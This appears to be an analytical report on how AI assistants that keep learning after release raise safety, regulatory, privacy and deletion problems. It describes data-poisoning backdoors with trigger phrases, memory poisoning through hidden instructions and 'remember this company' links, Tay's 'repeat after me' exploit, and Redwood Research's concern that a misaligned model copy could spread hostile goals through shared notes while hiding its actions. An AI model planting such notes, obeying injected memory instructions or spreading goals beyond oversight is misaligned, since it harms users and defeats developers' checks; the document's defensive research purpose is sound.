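Behdin and colleagues say that a fixed system either gets worse or needs people to step in, and that both carry risks. This is a good argument against leaving a model unchanged for years, but a weaker one against controlled training, in which people step in regularly. Behdin and colleagues accept that periodic retraining is also a form of continual learning, but they object that people decide when it happens and would let the system decide instead. This difference is crucial for safety testing, because people who choose when to update a model can also test the result.

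Language models can also keep up by reading new information, which wouldn't let a robot correct for a worn joint. If regulators withdraw a drug, a model with old weights may go on recommending it, but the developer can put the news in the context window or let the model search the web.

The argument also depends on a reward signal that people can trust. Lyft can count completed rides, but OpenAI used thumbs-up ratings from GPT-4o users, which helped make the model flatter people. Behdin and colleagues restrict their case to systems with trustworthy feedback, which excludes much of what people ask a chatbot.

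### Memory also changes behaviour after testing

An assistant with fixed weights can still change after release, because its answers depend on the memory m_u as well as the weights θ. Evaluators usually test the model with an empty or artificial m_u, but a year later it may hold hundreds of notes that no evaluator has seen. The online essay *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* points out that evaluators could write a large artificial memory but would struggle to imitate months of real experience in which each note led to the next.

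Notes can also carry a problem from one copy of a model to another. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* argues that this is currently the most plausible way for a model's copies to become consistently hostile to their developer's aims. A model might form a harmful goal only in rare situations that its tests never included, such as an unusually ambitious real-world task. If it writes that goal into a memory file or a shared codebase, other copies may read and adopt it. A copy with long-term goals would also have a reason to spread them, because more copies would then work towards the same end.

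Suppose one session in 100,000 produces such a note. A test of 10,000 sessions would have a 90% chance of finding none, but a service with a million sessions a day would produce about ten every day. Each note affects only one user's assistant when memories are separate, but could reach every copy if they all read the same notebook.

The evidence for this kind of spread is limited so far. Redwood Research's main example is xAI's chatbot Grok, which for a time in July 2025 often called itself "MechaHitler" on X. Redwood interprets this as a character trait that spread through text on the internet. xAI blamed a change to the bot's instructions that had made it echo users' posts, so an ordinary mistake by the developer was at least part of the cause. Redwood thinks deliberate spread is still quite unlikely because current models plan poorly over long periods and are bad at hiding what they do,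 but it expects models to improve at both. When it reviewed companies' safety reports on recent models, only Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos discussed the risk.

Text has a great advantage over weights because people and other programs can read it. A filter can check what an assistant has saved to memory, and a monitor can search many memories for the same strange sentence. A harmful note is also easy to delete, but the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative compares removing a harmful pattern from the weights to brain surgery. Deleting the whole memory restores the model that the evaluators tested, because its weights have not changed.

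Reading the notes does not catch everything. Redwood mentions that harmless-looking text could pass on a tendency that a monitor would not notice. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* also acknowledges that plain files are easier to copy than a model's weights, which would make it easier for an agent to set up new copies of its learned personality. The essay still favors text, and its greatest concern is memories that are both shared and unreadable. Monitoring can also intrude on users' privacy, since the notes a safety team would want to read may describe someone's health or marriage.

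### Laws that assume a version

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says that current rules, including the EU's AI Act, assume a clear line between developing a system and using it. That is broadly right, but the Act has provisions for continued learning in high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit.

Article 15 requires developers of such systems to reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence the system's later inputs. Article 43 requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", but changes to a system that keeps learning after release don't count as substantial if the provider planned and documented them at the first assessment. A company could therefore get a learning process approved along with the first version if it can describe in advance how the system and its performance will change. CodeBot's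 slow loss of its refusals would be hard to describe in advance because nobody planned it.

An ordinary chatbot is usually outside the Act's high-risk category, but the Act has separate duties for the general-purpose models behind chatbots. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a provider's later training as part of the same model's lifecycle. The duties therefore continue after an update, but the guidelines do not treat each checkpoint as a new model that needs its own assessment.

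California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, ties its requirements more directly to model versions. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning. A developer must publish a report when it releases a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The largest developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk in the report. The law doesn't define "substantially modified", but it requires these developers to explain how they decide what qualifies.

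The law's reporting rule works for a few large releases a year. A model updated every five hours would have about 1,750 versions a year, and each might differ too little from the last to need a report. A developer could address this by comparing each version with the last one it reported on, so that small changes add up. A new note in one user's memory would probably never require a report, since the law covers changes to the model.

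The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the most detailed approach, which covers medical devices that use AI. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with the device. The plan describes the intended changes and how the manufacturer will make and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again each time. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues suggest that provable bounds could support such plans, because a bound holds before anyone has seen the new data.

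The FDA's guidance also calls for manufacturers to specify whether a change will be global or local. A global change, such as new weights for software that reads X-rays, is the same on every device. A local change, such as adjusting an alarm to one patient's normal heart rate, differs between hospitals or patients. The manufacturer can test a global change once and then release it everywhere. Local changes may produce thousands of versions, so the tests have to cover the procedure that makes them and the limits within which it works. In a chatbot, an update to the core weights would be global and an edit to one user's memory would be local. Neither SB 53 nor the AI Act's provisions on continued learning make this distinction.

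## Attacks on what a system learns from users, from Tay to poisoned memories

A system that learns from its users can also learn from people who want to mislead it. An attacker can target a memory store, which usually affects one person, or the training data, which can affect everyone. Microsoft's chatbot Tay is the standard warning about learning from the public, though there is little evidence for the common claim that its training was poisoned.

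### Tay's day online

Microsoft launched Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016. The bot imitated a 19-year-old American girl and was meant for Americans aged 18 to 24. Microsoft built it from anonymised public data and text by professional comedians, according to New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm*. The company promised that Tay would get smarter the more people chatted with it.

Users of the message board 4chan started trying to provoke Tay that morning, with little success. Late in the afternoon someone found that Tay would repeat any text that followed the words "repeat after me", and instructions appeared on 4chan within minutes. Tay was soon tweeting racist abuse. Microsoft took it offline about 16 hours after launch, by which time it had tweeted more than 96,000 times.

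The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016) found that many of the worst of those tweets were text that users had asked Tay to repeat, but others were not. For example, when a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay replied that Gervais had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism".

In its first statement, Microsoft called Tay a machine learning project and said that "as it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate". Two days after the launch, the company apologised and blamed a coordinated attack that exploited a vulnerability. Microsoft did not explain in either statement what changed inside Tay when it learned.

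### Whether Tay's weights changed

Later accounts fill this gap more confidently than the evidence allows. PromptRiskDB reproduces an entry from a catalogue of attacks on AI kept by MITRE, a US research organisation. According to that entry, Tay used its conversations as training data, and attackers skewed this data through the "repeat after me" function. A retelling in the AI Incident Database describes Tay as absorbing the trolls' language and using it unprompted.

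Tay could repeat a phrase on command without learning anything. The Gervais answer is harder to explain. It could have come from the data Microsoft used before the launch, from a store of phrases that users had typed, or from weights that changed during the day. At least one person looked for text planted through the command and found no sign that Tay reused it later.

Tay's opinions were also inconsistent. Within 15 hours it called feminism a "cult" and a "cancer" and also tweeted "i love feminism now". This is weak evidence against weight changes, because training on a flood of hostile messages should have pushed most answers the same way. The mixture looks more like a bot assembling phrases from many sources.

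Reporters at the time described Tay as a learning system. Ingram (2016), in *Microsoft’s Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile*, called it an experiment in "real-time machine learning". But a bot can learn by saving text, without changing its weights. According to Tay's website, as quoted by Snopes (2016), chatting more would make the experience more personalised, which could mean that Tay kept notes about each user. Tay shows how quickly strangers can find a vulnerability in a public bot. It is poor evidence about what hostile users can do to a model's weights, which controlled experiments show much better.

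### 250 poisoned documents

In data poisoning, an attacker adds material to a model's training data to change how the model behaves. The attacker often aims for a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular phrase, called the trigger. The model otherwise behaves normally, so ordinary tests are likely to miss the backdoor.

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would be 260 million poisoned tokens. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), a joint project of Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models from scratch on data that included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each document taught the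 model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

The study measured gibberish by perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 50 means the model is as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely ones. An attack counted as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at all four model sizes, and the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training.

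| Parameters | Training tokens | Share of tokens in the 250 documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The poisoned share of the training data fell more than twentyfold from the smallest model to the largest, but the attack worked about equally well. One reason may be that larger models need fewer examples to learn, which offsets the dilution. Another possible reason is that clean text doesn't contain the trigger, so training on more of it does little to change what the model has learned to do after the trigger. Similarly, in the three-weight network described earlier, training on task B didn't change the first weight because its input was always 0.

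In another experiment, a trigger made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German. When Souly and colleagues continued training the model on clean data alone, this backdoor slowly weakened.

### What the experiment leaves open

Making a model produce gibberish is a nuisance, but a useful attack would have to do more. Anthropic notes that earlier work found it harder to plant backdoors that produce insecure code or bypass safety training. It is also unclear whether 250 documents would be enough for models far larger than 13 billion parameters. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and they describe previous findings on this as inconclusive.

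They did poison that later stage directly, by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests except when the request ended with a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered most, even when they increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. This attack requires access to the fine-tuning data, which is harder to tamper with than the public web.

A company that fine-tunes on its users' chats gives them some of that access. The experiments used prepared datasets rather than real chats, so they don't show how many hostile conversations would get past a company's filters, but they suggest that having hundreds of millions of honest users gives little protection in itself. Attackers can also use ratings. In 2023 Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr planted a backdoor by poisoning the human preferences used to train a reward model. A group that agreed on which answers to reward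 could do more precise damage than the well-meant ratings that caused OpenAI's flattery problem.

### How much poison gets through the filters

The attacker's documents must also survive the developer's data processing. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often this would happen to comments posted on other people's web pages. To avoid harming real sites, they inserted the comments into saved copies of pages and ran those through the filters used for Dolma 3, a public training dataset. The chance that an attempt on a random page succeeds is

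P(page has comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page survives filtering)

= 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

or about 0.13%. To get 250 poisoned pages into the dataset, an attacker would therefore have to try about 190,000 pages. Graf and colleagues consider that feasible with automated commenting.

The filters removed about 94% of the poisoned pages and about 93% of the same kind of pages with their original comments, so they did not distinguish hostile comments from honest ones. They screen for spam, foreign languages and poor writing, and a fluent false claim has none of these. Filtering still made the attack about 18 times as laborious.

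Having a model rewrite the training text worked better against some attacks. It removed gibberish but preserved about two-thirds of the planted false claims. Developers also can't rely on searching the training data for triggers, because some backdoors work even when the trigger never appears there, as *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work.

Later training on clean data helped more. Graf and colleagues trained small models on comments that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, and then fine-tuned them on clean chats. A model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the bias, and one with 709 million kept less than 15%. If the trend continues in larger models, fine-tuning would remove most of this kind of poison from assistants, but the largest model in the experiment had only 1.3 billion parameters.

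### Planted memories

An attacker can poison a system's memory without a training run. MITRE's *AI Agent Context Poisoning* defines the broader technique as manipulating the context that an agent's model reads, which includes getting the model to save instructions or preferences to memory. The attacker's text then reappears in later chats as if the user had wanted it there.

In February 2025, Johann Rehberger, who also investigated ChatGPT's memory summary, showed that hidden instructions in a document could add false facts about a user to Google Gemini's long-term memory after the user asked for a summary of the document. Google rated the risk as low, partly because the attacker first had to trick someone into opening the document.

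A year later, Microsoft (2026) reported that ordinary companies were trying something similar. Many websites have a button that opens an AI assistant with a request to summarise the page. Some companies added a request to remember them as a trusted source. Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers found 50 such requests from 31 companies in links sent by email. The companies included health and financial services and a security vendor. Some tried to save whole paragraphs of advertising to the assistant's memory. Free tools let website owners add the buttons without writing any code.

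Microsoft does not report how many of these attempts succeeded. Results varied between assistants and over time, and several previously reported attacks on Microsoft's Copilot no longer worked. The incentive is still clear from an example Microsoft invented, in which a finance chief clicks a summary button on a company's blog and forgets about it. Weeks later, the assistant recommends that company for a large cloud contract.

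*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, points out that a poisoned entry can take effect long after the attacker's session has ended. The delay makes the cause hard to find, because the current conversation contains nothing hostile.

### The two attacks compared

| | Planted note in a private memory | Poisoned core weights |
|---|---|---|
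| Who is affected | One user | Potentially every user, though a backdoor needs its trigger |
| How soon | The next relevant chat | After the next training run and release |
| How long it lasts | Until someone deletes or replaces the note | As long as the model is in use, and longer if the next one trains on the same data |
| How people notice | By reading the saved notes | By chance, or by testing with the right trigger |
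| How to undo it | Delete the note and any copies | Restore a clean checkpoint, or remove the data and retrain |

Private memory limits the damage from each successful attack, but an attacker can still reach many people. If a million people see a hostile button, 1% click it and half of those attempts work, 5,000 assistants will store the same planted note. Each victim, however, will see only one odd recommendation.

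If a model's weights are poisoned, the developer may have no clean version to restore, because a backdoor from the first stage of training is in every later checkpoint. Even to retrain from scratch, the developer has to find the poisoned data, or the new model will learn the backdoor again.

A planted note is easiest to find in a list of separate notes. ChatGPT's dreaming process could turn "remember this company as a trusted source" into "prefers this company", which looks like a fact about the user.

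### Shared stores and agents that act

Memory loses much of its advantage when people share it. Suppose each of 200 employees has a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving a planted note in any month. With private memories, the company can expect one poisoned assistant about every five months. If all the assistants share one memory, a single careless employee can expose all 200, and the chance of this happening is 18% each month and 91% over a year. Agents can also copy notes to one another, so an outsider could start the problem that Redwood Research fears from a misaligned model.

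A poisoned memory does more harm when the assistant can act. A user can reject a bad recommendation, but an agent may order, without asking, from a supplier that an attacker planted in its memory, and deleting the memory afterwards doesn't recover the money. Ding and colleagues warn that a stored preference can silently fill in the details of an action, such as which account to use.

A planted note could also reach the core weights, since OpenAI may train on saved memories when a user's settings allow it. The same advertisement planted in thousands of memories could supply far more than 250 training examples. Removing duplicates would catch identical notes but might miss reworded ones. This is a possibility rather than a documented attack.

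### Defences for the memory store

Microsoft says it protects Copilot by blocking known attack patterns, separating the user's instructions from outside content, letting users see and delete their memories, and monitoring for new attacks. It does not publish success rates for any of these safeguards.

The summary buttons show a weakness in separating instructions from content. The link puts the attacker's words into the box where the user types, so they look like the user's own. A source record therefore has to include the fact that the text came from a link, as well as which account sent it. The system could then refuse to save anything from that message, or ask the user first. This would sometimes annoy people, because they do want assistants to remember things from documents, such as the dates in an itinerary.

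Microsoft also advises people to delete memories they don't remember creating. That works for a short list of notes the user asked for. But ChatGPT had saved most of the notes in Dash and colleagues' study without being asked, so most genuine notes would look unfamiliar too. Showing the source beside each note would make the check much easier.

Write permissions matter more for a shared store. A company could let every assistant read the common notes but require a person to approve new ones. In the example of the 200 employees, a reviewer who caught 90% of planted notes would cut the monthly risk from 18% to about 2%. Ding and colleagues reviewed 435 works and found that research has paid less attention to such controls than to storing and finding memories.

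Agents need a further check when they act. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026) recommends separating the ability to write text from the authority to act. For example, an assistant might draft a message about a refund but need separate approval to issue the refund. A planted note could still distort the draft, but it couldn't authorise the refund.

### Defences for the training data

A developer's main advantage over an attacker is time. Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker must choose the poisoned text first, and the developer can then inspect both the data and the trained model. Waiting before training on new chats gives the developer more time to spot a campaign and remove everything from the accounts behind it. Cursor's five-hour cycle leaves little time for such a delay. Neither Souly and colleagues nor Graf and colleagues measured how much a delay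 helps.

Source records also help here, provided that the developer uses them to limit the number of examples from each account. This would fit the findings better than limiting each source's share of the data. For the 13-billion-parameter model, a cap of 0.01% per source would still allow 26 million tokens from one source, about 60 times as many as the 250 documents contained. An attacker could get around a limit on examples by using many accounts, but that would cost more and leave more traces.

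## Deleting one user's data from a memory store and from weights

Suppose the vegetarian user once told ChatGPT that a doctor had diagnosed her with anaemia, and now wants OpenAI to delete the diagnosis everywhere. She can find most of the stored copies herself. But if her chat has already been used to train a model, neither she nor OpenAI can locate it in the model's weights.

### Removing the diagnosis from the memory store

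The note is only one of several copies of a remembered fact. The table is based on OpenAI's instructions for removing such a fact and the time limits in its *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*.

| Where the diagnosis may be | What she does | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| A saved memory | Deletes the entry | A log, for up to 30 days |
| The memory summary | Deletes the item | The chat it came from |
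| The original chat, including an archived one | Deletes the chat | OpenAI's copy, normally for up to 30 days |
| A blood test saved in her file library | Deletes the file | In company workspaces, backups for up to 30 more days |
| A clinic's email in a connected Gmail account | Disconnects Gmail | Past chats that already used the email |

Deletion can fail if even one copy is missed. If she deletes the note but keeps the chat, the background process that maintains ChatGPT's memory could read the chat and record the diagnosis again. If she deletes only the chat, a separate saved memory stays. A summary might also keep the information in other words, such as "looks for iron-rich recipes", which a search for "anaemia" would miss.

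This is tedious, but each copy has a location and an owner. *Learning to Remember* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of memory in language models, rates stores outside the model as the strongest kind for tracing where information came from and logging its deletion, and memory inside the model as the weakest. Developers still have to design systems to delete data well. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) lists support for deletion requests among the goals of a memory system and warns that it conflicts with usefulness, which tempts developers to store everything.

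A court can also override a user's deletion. For several months in 2025, a US court order in the *New York Times* copyright lawsuit required OpenAI to keep consumer chats it would normally have deleted. OpenAI told users the order did not change which chats it trained on.

### Memory, chat history and training

ChatGPT users can turn memory off, delete chats and opt out of training, but none of these covers the others. OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* calls the memory and training controls "separate settings".

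| Action | Effect on memory | Effect on saved chats | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning memory off | ChatGPT stops personalising its answers | None | None |
| Deleting a chat | Notes saved from it stay | OpenAI removes the chat, normally within 30 days | It doesn't change models already trained on the chat |
| Opting out of training | None | None | OpenAI leaves new conversations out |

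If the user only turns memory off, ChatGPT stops bringing up her anaemia, but OpenAI may still train on the chat where she mentioned it. If she later turns memory back on, ChatGPT can rebuild the note from that chat. If she only opts out of training, ChatGPT keeps using the diagnosis in its answers to her.

Even when a user has opted out, OpenAI may train on an entire conversation if the user rates an answer in it with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. It may also train on sessions in Daybreak, a programme that gives approved people access for sensitive security work, whatever their usual setting. Codex has a separate setting for data from a programmer's working environment, and voice chats have another.

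### How chats enter controlled training

The three largest assistants have different rules for personal accounts. Business accounts usually have stricter terms, and OpenAI and Anthropic don't train on their data by default.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission to train | On until the user turns it off | The user chooses | Long tied to chat history, now becoming a separate setting |
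| A deleted chat | Normally gone within 30 days | Gone from main storage within 30 days | Copies seen by human reviewers stay for up to three years |
| Copies kept for training | De-identified copies can outlast deletion | Up to five years, de-identified | Saved history lasts 18 months by default |
| Temporary or incognito chats | Up to 30 days | 30 days by default | Around two months under the new rules |

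Anthropic used to leave most consumer chats out of training. On 28 August 2025, its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) let people with Free, Pro and Max accounts choose whether their chats could be used to train Claude. Existing users had until 8 October 2025 to decide, and after that they had to choose before they could continue using Claude. The switch in the pop-up was already set to on, so some people probably agreed without meaning to. Anthropic keeps data for up to five years if the user agrees, and for 30 days, as before, if they refuse. The new terms covered only new chats and old ones that the user resumed.

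Even if a user refuses to let Anthropic train on their chats, the company may use conversations that its safety systems flag to train models for its safeguards team, according to its article *Is my data used for model training?* (2026). Anthropic doesn't train on the raw contents of connected services such as Google Drive, but it may train on text that a user copies from them into a chat.

Until recently, Gemini users who wanted to keep their chat history had to let Google train on it. A single setting, Keep Activity, controlled both and was on by default for adults, according to *Scope and opt-out of model training on Gemini personal account chats* (2026), which cites Google's help pages as of 8 November. On 17 November, McNeal (2026), in *Google now lets Gemini users opt out of AI training*, reported that Google would split this setting in two worldwide over the following weeks. Сизов (2026),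 in *Google зберігатиме чати Gemini протягом 2 місяців, замість 72 годин*, a Ukrainian news report, explains that both new settings are initially off for people who had Keep Activity off. For everyone else, history stays on and training is a separate choice.

At the same time, Google also extended how long it keeps chats when history is off, from 72 hours to around two months, and gave safety as the reason. Dellinger (2026), in *Google to Keep AI Chat Logs for Two Months*, notes that this is about twice as long as OpenAI and Anthropic keep similar chats.

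Removing the link between a chat and its author before training or human review protects the author but makes later deletion harder. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) explains that reviewed chats remain after a user deletes their activity because the chats are no longer connected to the account. OpenAI makes a similar exception for chats it has already de-identified. If a user had pasted a letter from her doctor into one of these chats, her name could still be in the text, but the company could no longer find the chat through her account.

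Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* states that when a user opts out or deletes a chat, the data is excluded from future training but stays in models already trained and in training runs already in progress.

### Why a trained fact has no address

After T gradient steps, a model's weights are

θ_T = θ_0 − η(g_1 + g_2 + … + g_T)

where g_t is the gradient at step t. It looks as though a developer could record the gradient from the user's chat and add it back to cancel that step. A model with a single weight w shows why this fails.

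Suppose the loss is half the squared error and the learning rate is 0.5, so each step moves the weight w halfway to the right answer for that example. The user's example has the answer 10, which moves w from 0 to 5. Someone else's example has the answer 4, which then moves w to 4.5. Cancelling the user's step means subtracting 5, which leaves −0.5, but a model that had never trained on her example would have ended at 2. The size and direction of the second step depended on the value of w after the first, so her example also affected the other person's update. In a real run, thousands of later steps depend on hers, and each one changes billions of weights. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) describes the same problem in systems that learn in their weights after release.

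Weights can nevertheless hold exact text. In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered 604 passages of training data from OpenAI's GPT-2. Some contained people's names, phone numbers and email addresses, and a few of these passages each appeared in only one training document. In 2023 Milad Nasr and colleagues extracted more than 10,000 different memorised passages from ChatGPT with about $200 of queries. ChatGPT rarely reproduced such text in ordinary use, so normal testing would have underestimated how much it had memorised.

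Most of the recovered text came from the public web, and models memorise repeated passages far more readily than passages that appear only once in the training data. A single remark about anaemia, in a chat without the user's name, would probably be impossible to recover. A widely copied document containing her name would be a greater risk. Larger models also tend to memorise more.

### Retraining without the data

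A developer can remove a chat's influence completely by retraining the model without the chat, starting from a point before the model saw it. Retraining a leading model for each request costs far too much, so in practice the influence lasts until a successor is trained from weights that never learned from the chat. If the developer builds the successor on the old model's weights, the influence carries over.

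Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a cheaper exact method in 2021. The developer divides the data into parts, called shards, trains a separate model on each and combines their answers. With 20 shards, one deletion request means retraining one model on a twentieth of the data. But 20 requests spread at random would affect about 64% of the shards, since

1 − (19/20)²⁰ ≈ 0.64

A service with hundreds of millions of users would soon have to retrain all of the models. Each model also learns from less data, which makes the combined answers worse on difficult tasks.

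The problem comes more from pooling people's data than from using weights. If a company trained a personal adapter on one user's chats alone, deleting the adapter file would remove everything it had learned from them. Deleting the memory rows that Li wrote for each user would be just as complete, as long as the shared adapter that reads them has never trained on that user's facts. Developers can also build weights in which facts fade, but fading over months does little for a user who wants a fact deleted immediately.

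### Approximate unlearning

Approximate unlearning tries to get close to the retrained model by adjusting the existing one. A common method does further training with the loss

L = −L_forget + λ · L_retain

L_forget is the usual loss on the text to remove. Because of the minus sign, training raises this loss, so the model gives the text a lower probability. L_retain is the loss on other text, which training keeps low to preserve the model's other abilities, and λ sets the balance between the two terms.

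Unlearning can make a model less likely to produce information without removing it from the weights. Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues showed this in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025). They applied unlearning methods to models that had learned news articles and books, then quantised the models, which means storing the weights with fewer digits to save memory. With methods designed to preserve other abilities, the models retained an average of 21% of the knowledge that was meant to be removed. After quantisation to four bits per weight, they retained 83%.

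Quantisation, which rounds a model's weights, can restore knowledge that unlearning removed, because some unlearning methods change the weights only slightly. For example, if unlearning moves a weight from 0.53 to 0.51 and quantisation rounds to the nearest 0.1, both values become 0.5 and the edit is lost. Developers routinely quantise models to make them cheaper to run, so they could restore deleted knowledge without meaning to.

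Further training can also restore removed information. In a 2025 comparison by Zora Che and colleagues, 16 steps of fine-tuning undid the effects of leading methods for removing hazardous knowledge. In a stricter test, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger (2024) fine-tuned a model on some of the facts it had unlearned, then asked about other removed facts that could not be worked out from those. The model regained 88% of the accuracy it had before unlearning, so the information had still been in the weights.

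Better methods need more computation. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), Bruce Lee and colleagues trained a partly erased copy of a model to imitate the unlearned one. The copy mostly did not pick up knowledge that the unlearned model no longer showed in its answers. It was about as resistant to relearning that knowledge as a model retrained from scratch, and producing it took 60% to 80% as much computation, which is still far too much for one person's request.

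These experiments removed books, news or large bodies of technical knowledge. A single chat changes the weights much less, so less of it could resurface after unlearning. Its removal is also harder to check, because if the model never recited the chat before unlearning, the developer has no earlier output to compare against.

Companies can instead filter the output. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped responding whenever it was about to write certain names, including "David Mayer". OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged that name by mistake. Such a filter works immediately, but it doesn't change the weights, and it affects everyone who shares the name.

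### The right to erasure

Article 17 of the GDPR lets people require a company to erase their personal data in certain circumstances, such as when they withdraw the consent the company relied on or when the company no longer needs the data. The company normally has a month to respond, and it can refuse on some grounds, such as freedom of expression or a legal duty to keep the data. The right plainly covers a note about a user's health that is linked to her account. It covers model weights only if they contain personal data.

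Hamburg's data protection authority argued in July 2024 that a language model's weights do not contain personal data. It reasoned that a model breaks text into fragments and stores numbers that describe how the fragments relate, with no record about any individual. On this view, a company that only stores a model isn't processing personal data. People can exercise their rights over the training data and the service's output about them, but they can't demand a change to the model itself.

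The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, took a different view in an opinion of 17 December 2024. It said that regulators must judge each model separately, and that a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant risk that someone could extract the personal data of people in the training set from the model or obtain it through queries, even unintentionally. Regulators must consider all the means that someone is reasonably likely to use to get the data.

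The experiments on memorised text support the Board's test. If anyone can extract a stranger's phone number from a model, it matters little to the stranger that the model stores it as numerical weights. Hamburg's description is still accurate for most training data, since most chats leave nothing that anyone could recover. Under the Board's test, a developer can claim that a model is anonymous if it has evidence, such as failed extraction attempts.

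The Board also said that a regulator may order a company to delete unlawfully used data or, if that isn't enough, the whole dataset or the model. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required the photo company Everalbum to delete face recognition algorithms that it had developed with users' photos.

Courts have since considered a related question in copyright law. On 11 November 2025, a Munich court ruled against OpenAI over nine German songs, holding that the model contained the memorised lyrics and that this was a form of copying. A week earlier, in Getty Images' case against Stability AI, the High Court in London had held that an image model that doesn't store its training images is not an infringing copy. Neither ruling settles what counts as personal data, but the Munich court's reasoning weakens the argument that a model can't contain text because it stores only numbers.

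The EU's Court of Justice held in September 2025 that coded records can be personal data for an organisation able to identify the people in them, but not necessarily for one that cannot. By analogy, the same weights might be personal data for one holder and anonymous for another. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR that would require a developer that found sensitive data, such as health information, in a model to remove it. If removal took disproportionate effort, the developer could instead prevent the data from appearing in the model's output, which would give output filters a legal role.

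### Learning from everyone without retaining anyone

The best reply to these worries is that weights can learn from private data without holding on to any one person's. Differential privacy makes this precise. Let D be the data of all users and D′ the same data without one of them. A training procedure M is differentially private if, for every set S of models it might produce,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

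and the same holds with D and D′ swapped. A small ε (epsilon) means that training gives nearly the same range of results whether or not the user took part. The δ (delta) allows for a very small probability that the first limit fails. A user with this protection has little reason to ask for deletion, because the model is almost what it would have been without her.

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 1% chance that a certain user's data was in the training set. Studying the model can multiply the odds by at most e^ε (ignoring δ). With ε = 1, the observer's estimate can rise to at most about 2.7%. With ε = 9, it could in theory reach almost 99%. These are worst cases, and real attacks usually reveal much less.

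Google uses the method in Gboard, its keyboard for phones, to train the models that suggest the next word. Training works in rounds:

1. Google sends the current model to several thousand phones.
2. Each phone calculates an update from what its owner has typed, and the text stays on the phone.
3. The software shrinks any update above a fixed size, so that no phone can have a large effect.
4. The server combines the updates and adds random noise, which hides the contribution of any single phone.

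Google announced its first Gboard model with a formal guarantee of this kind in 2022, for users in Spain. Training took 2,000 rounds over six days, with 6,500 phones in each round, and no phone took part more than once in 24 hours. The guarantee corresponds to an ε of roughly 9 with a δ of 10⁻¹⁰. By February 2024 Google had launched more than 30 such models, with ε between 0.994 and 13.69 and the same δ. All of Gboard's neural models for next-word prediction then had a guarantee, and Google said it would require one for every future launch. The higher ε values give weak formal protection, though Google still limited each phone's influence and added noise.

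Gboard's first private model had only about 1.3 million parameters. Larger models are harder to train this way because the noise affects every weight. In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a billion-parameter language model trained from scratch with an ε of at most 2. Google found no sign that it had memorised its training text, but judged it about as useful as non-private models from five years earlier. Its guarantee covers each sequence of 1,024 tokens rather than each person, so someone whose details appear in many sequences has much less protection.

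The guarantee that protects the user also keeps the model from remembering her. Suppose a model trained without her chats would name her condition correctly in 0.1% of its answers. With ε = 1, and again ignoring δ, a model trained on her chats could do so in at most 0.27%. For it to be right 99% of the time, ε would have to be at least 6.9. Some Gboard models have a higher ε, but they are still very unlikely to learn a fact from one person, because training limits each phone's update and adds noise. Gboard therefore uses a personal dictionary, separate from the shared model, to store the unusual names and words that a user types, and the user can delete them.
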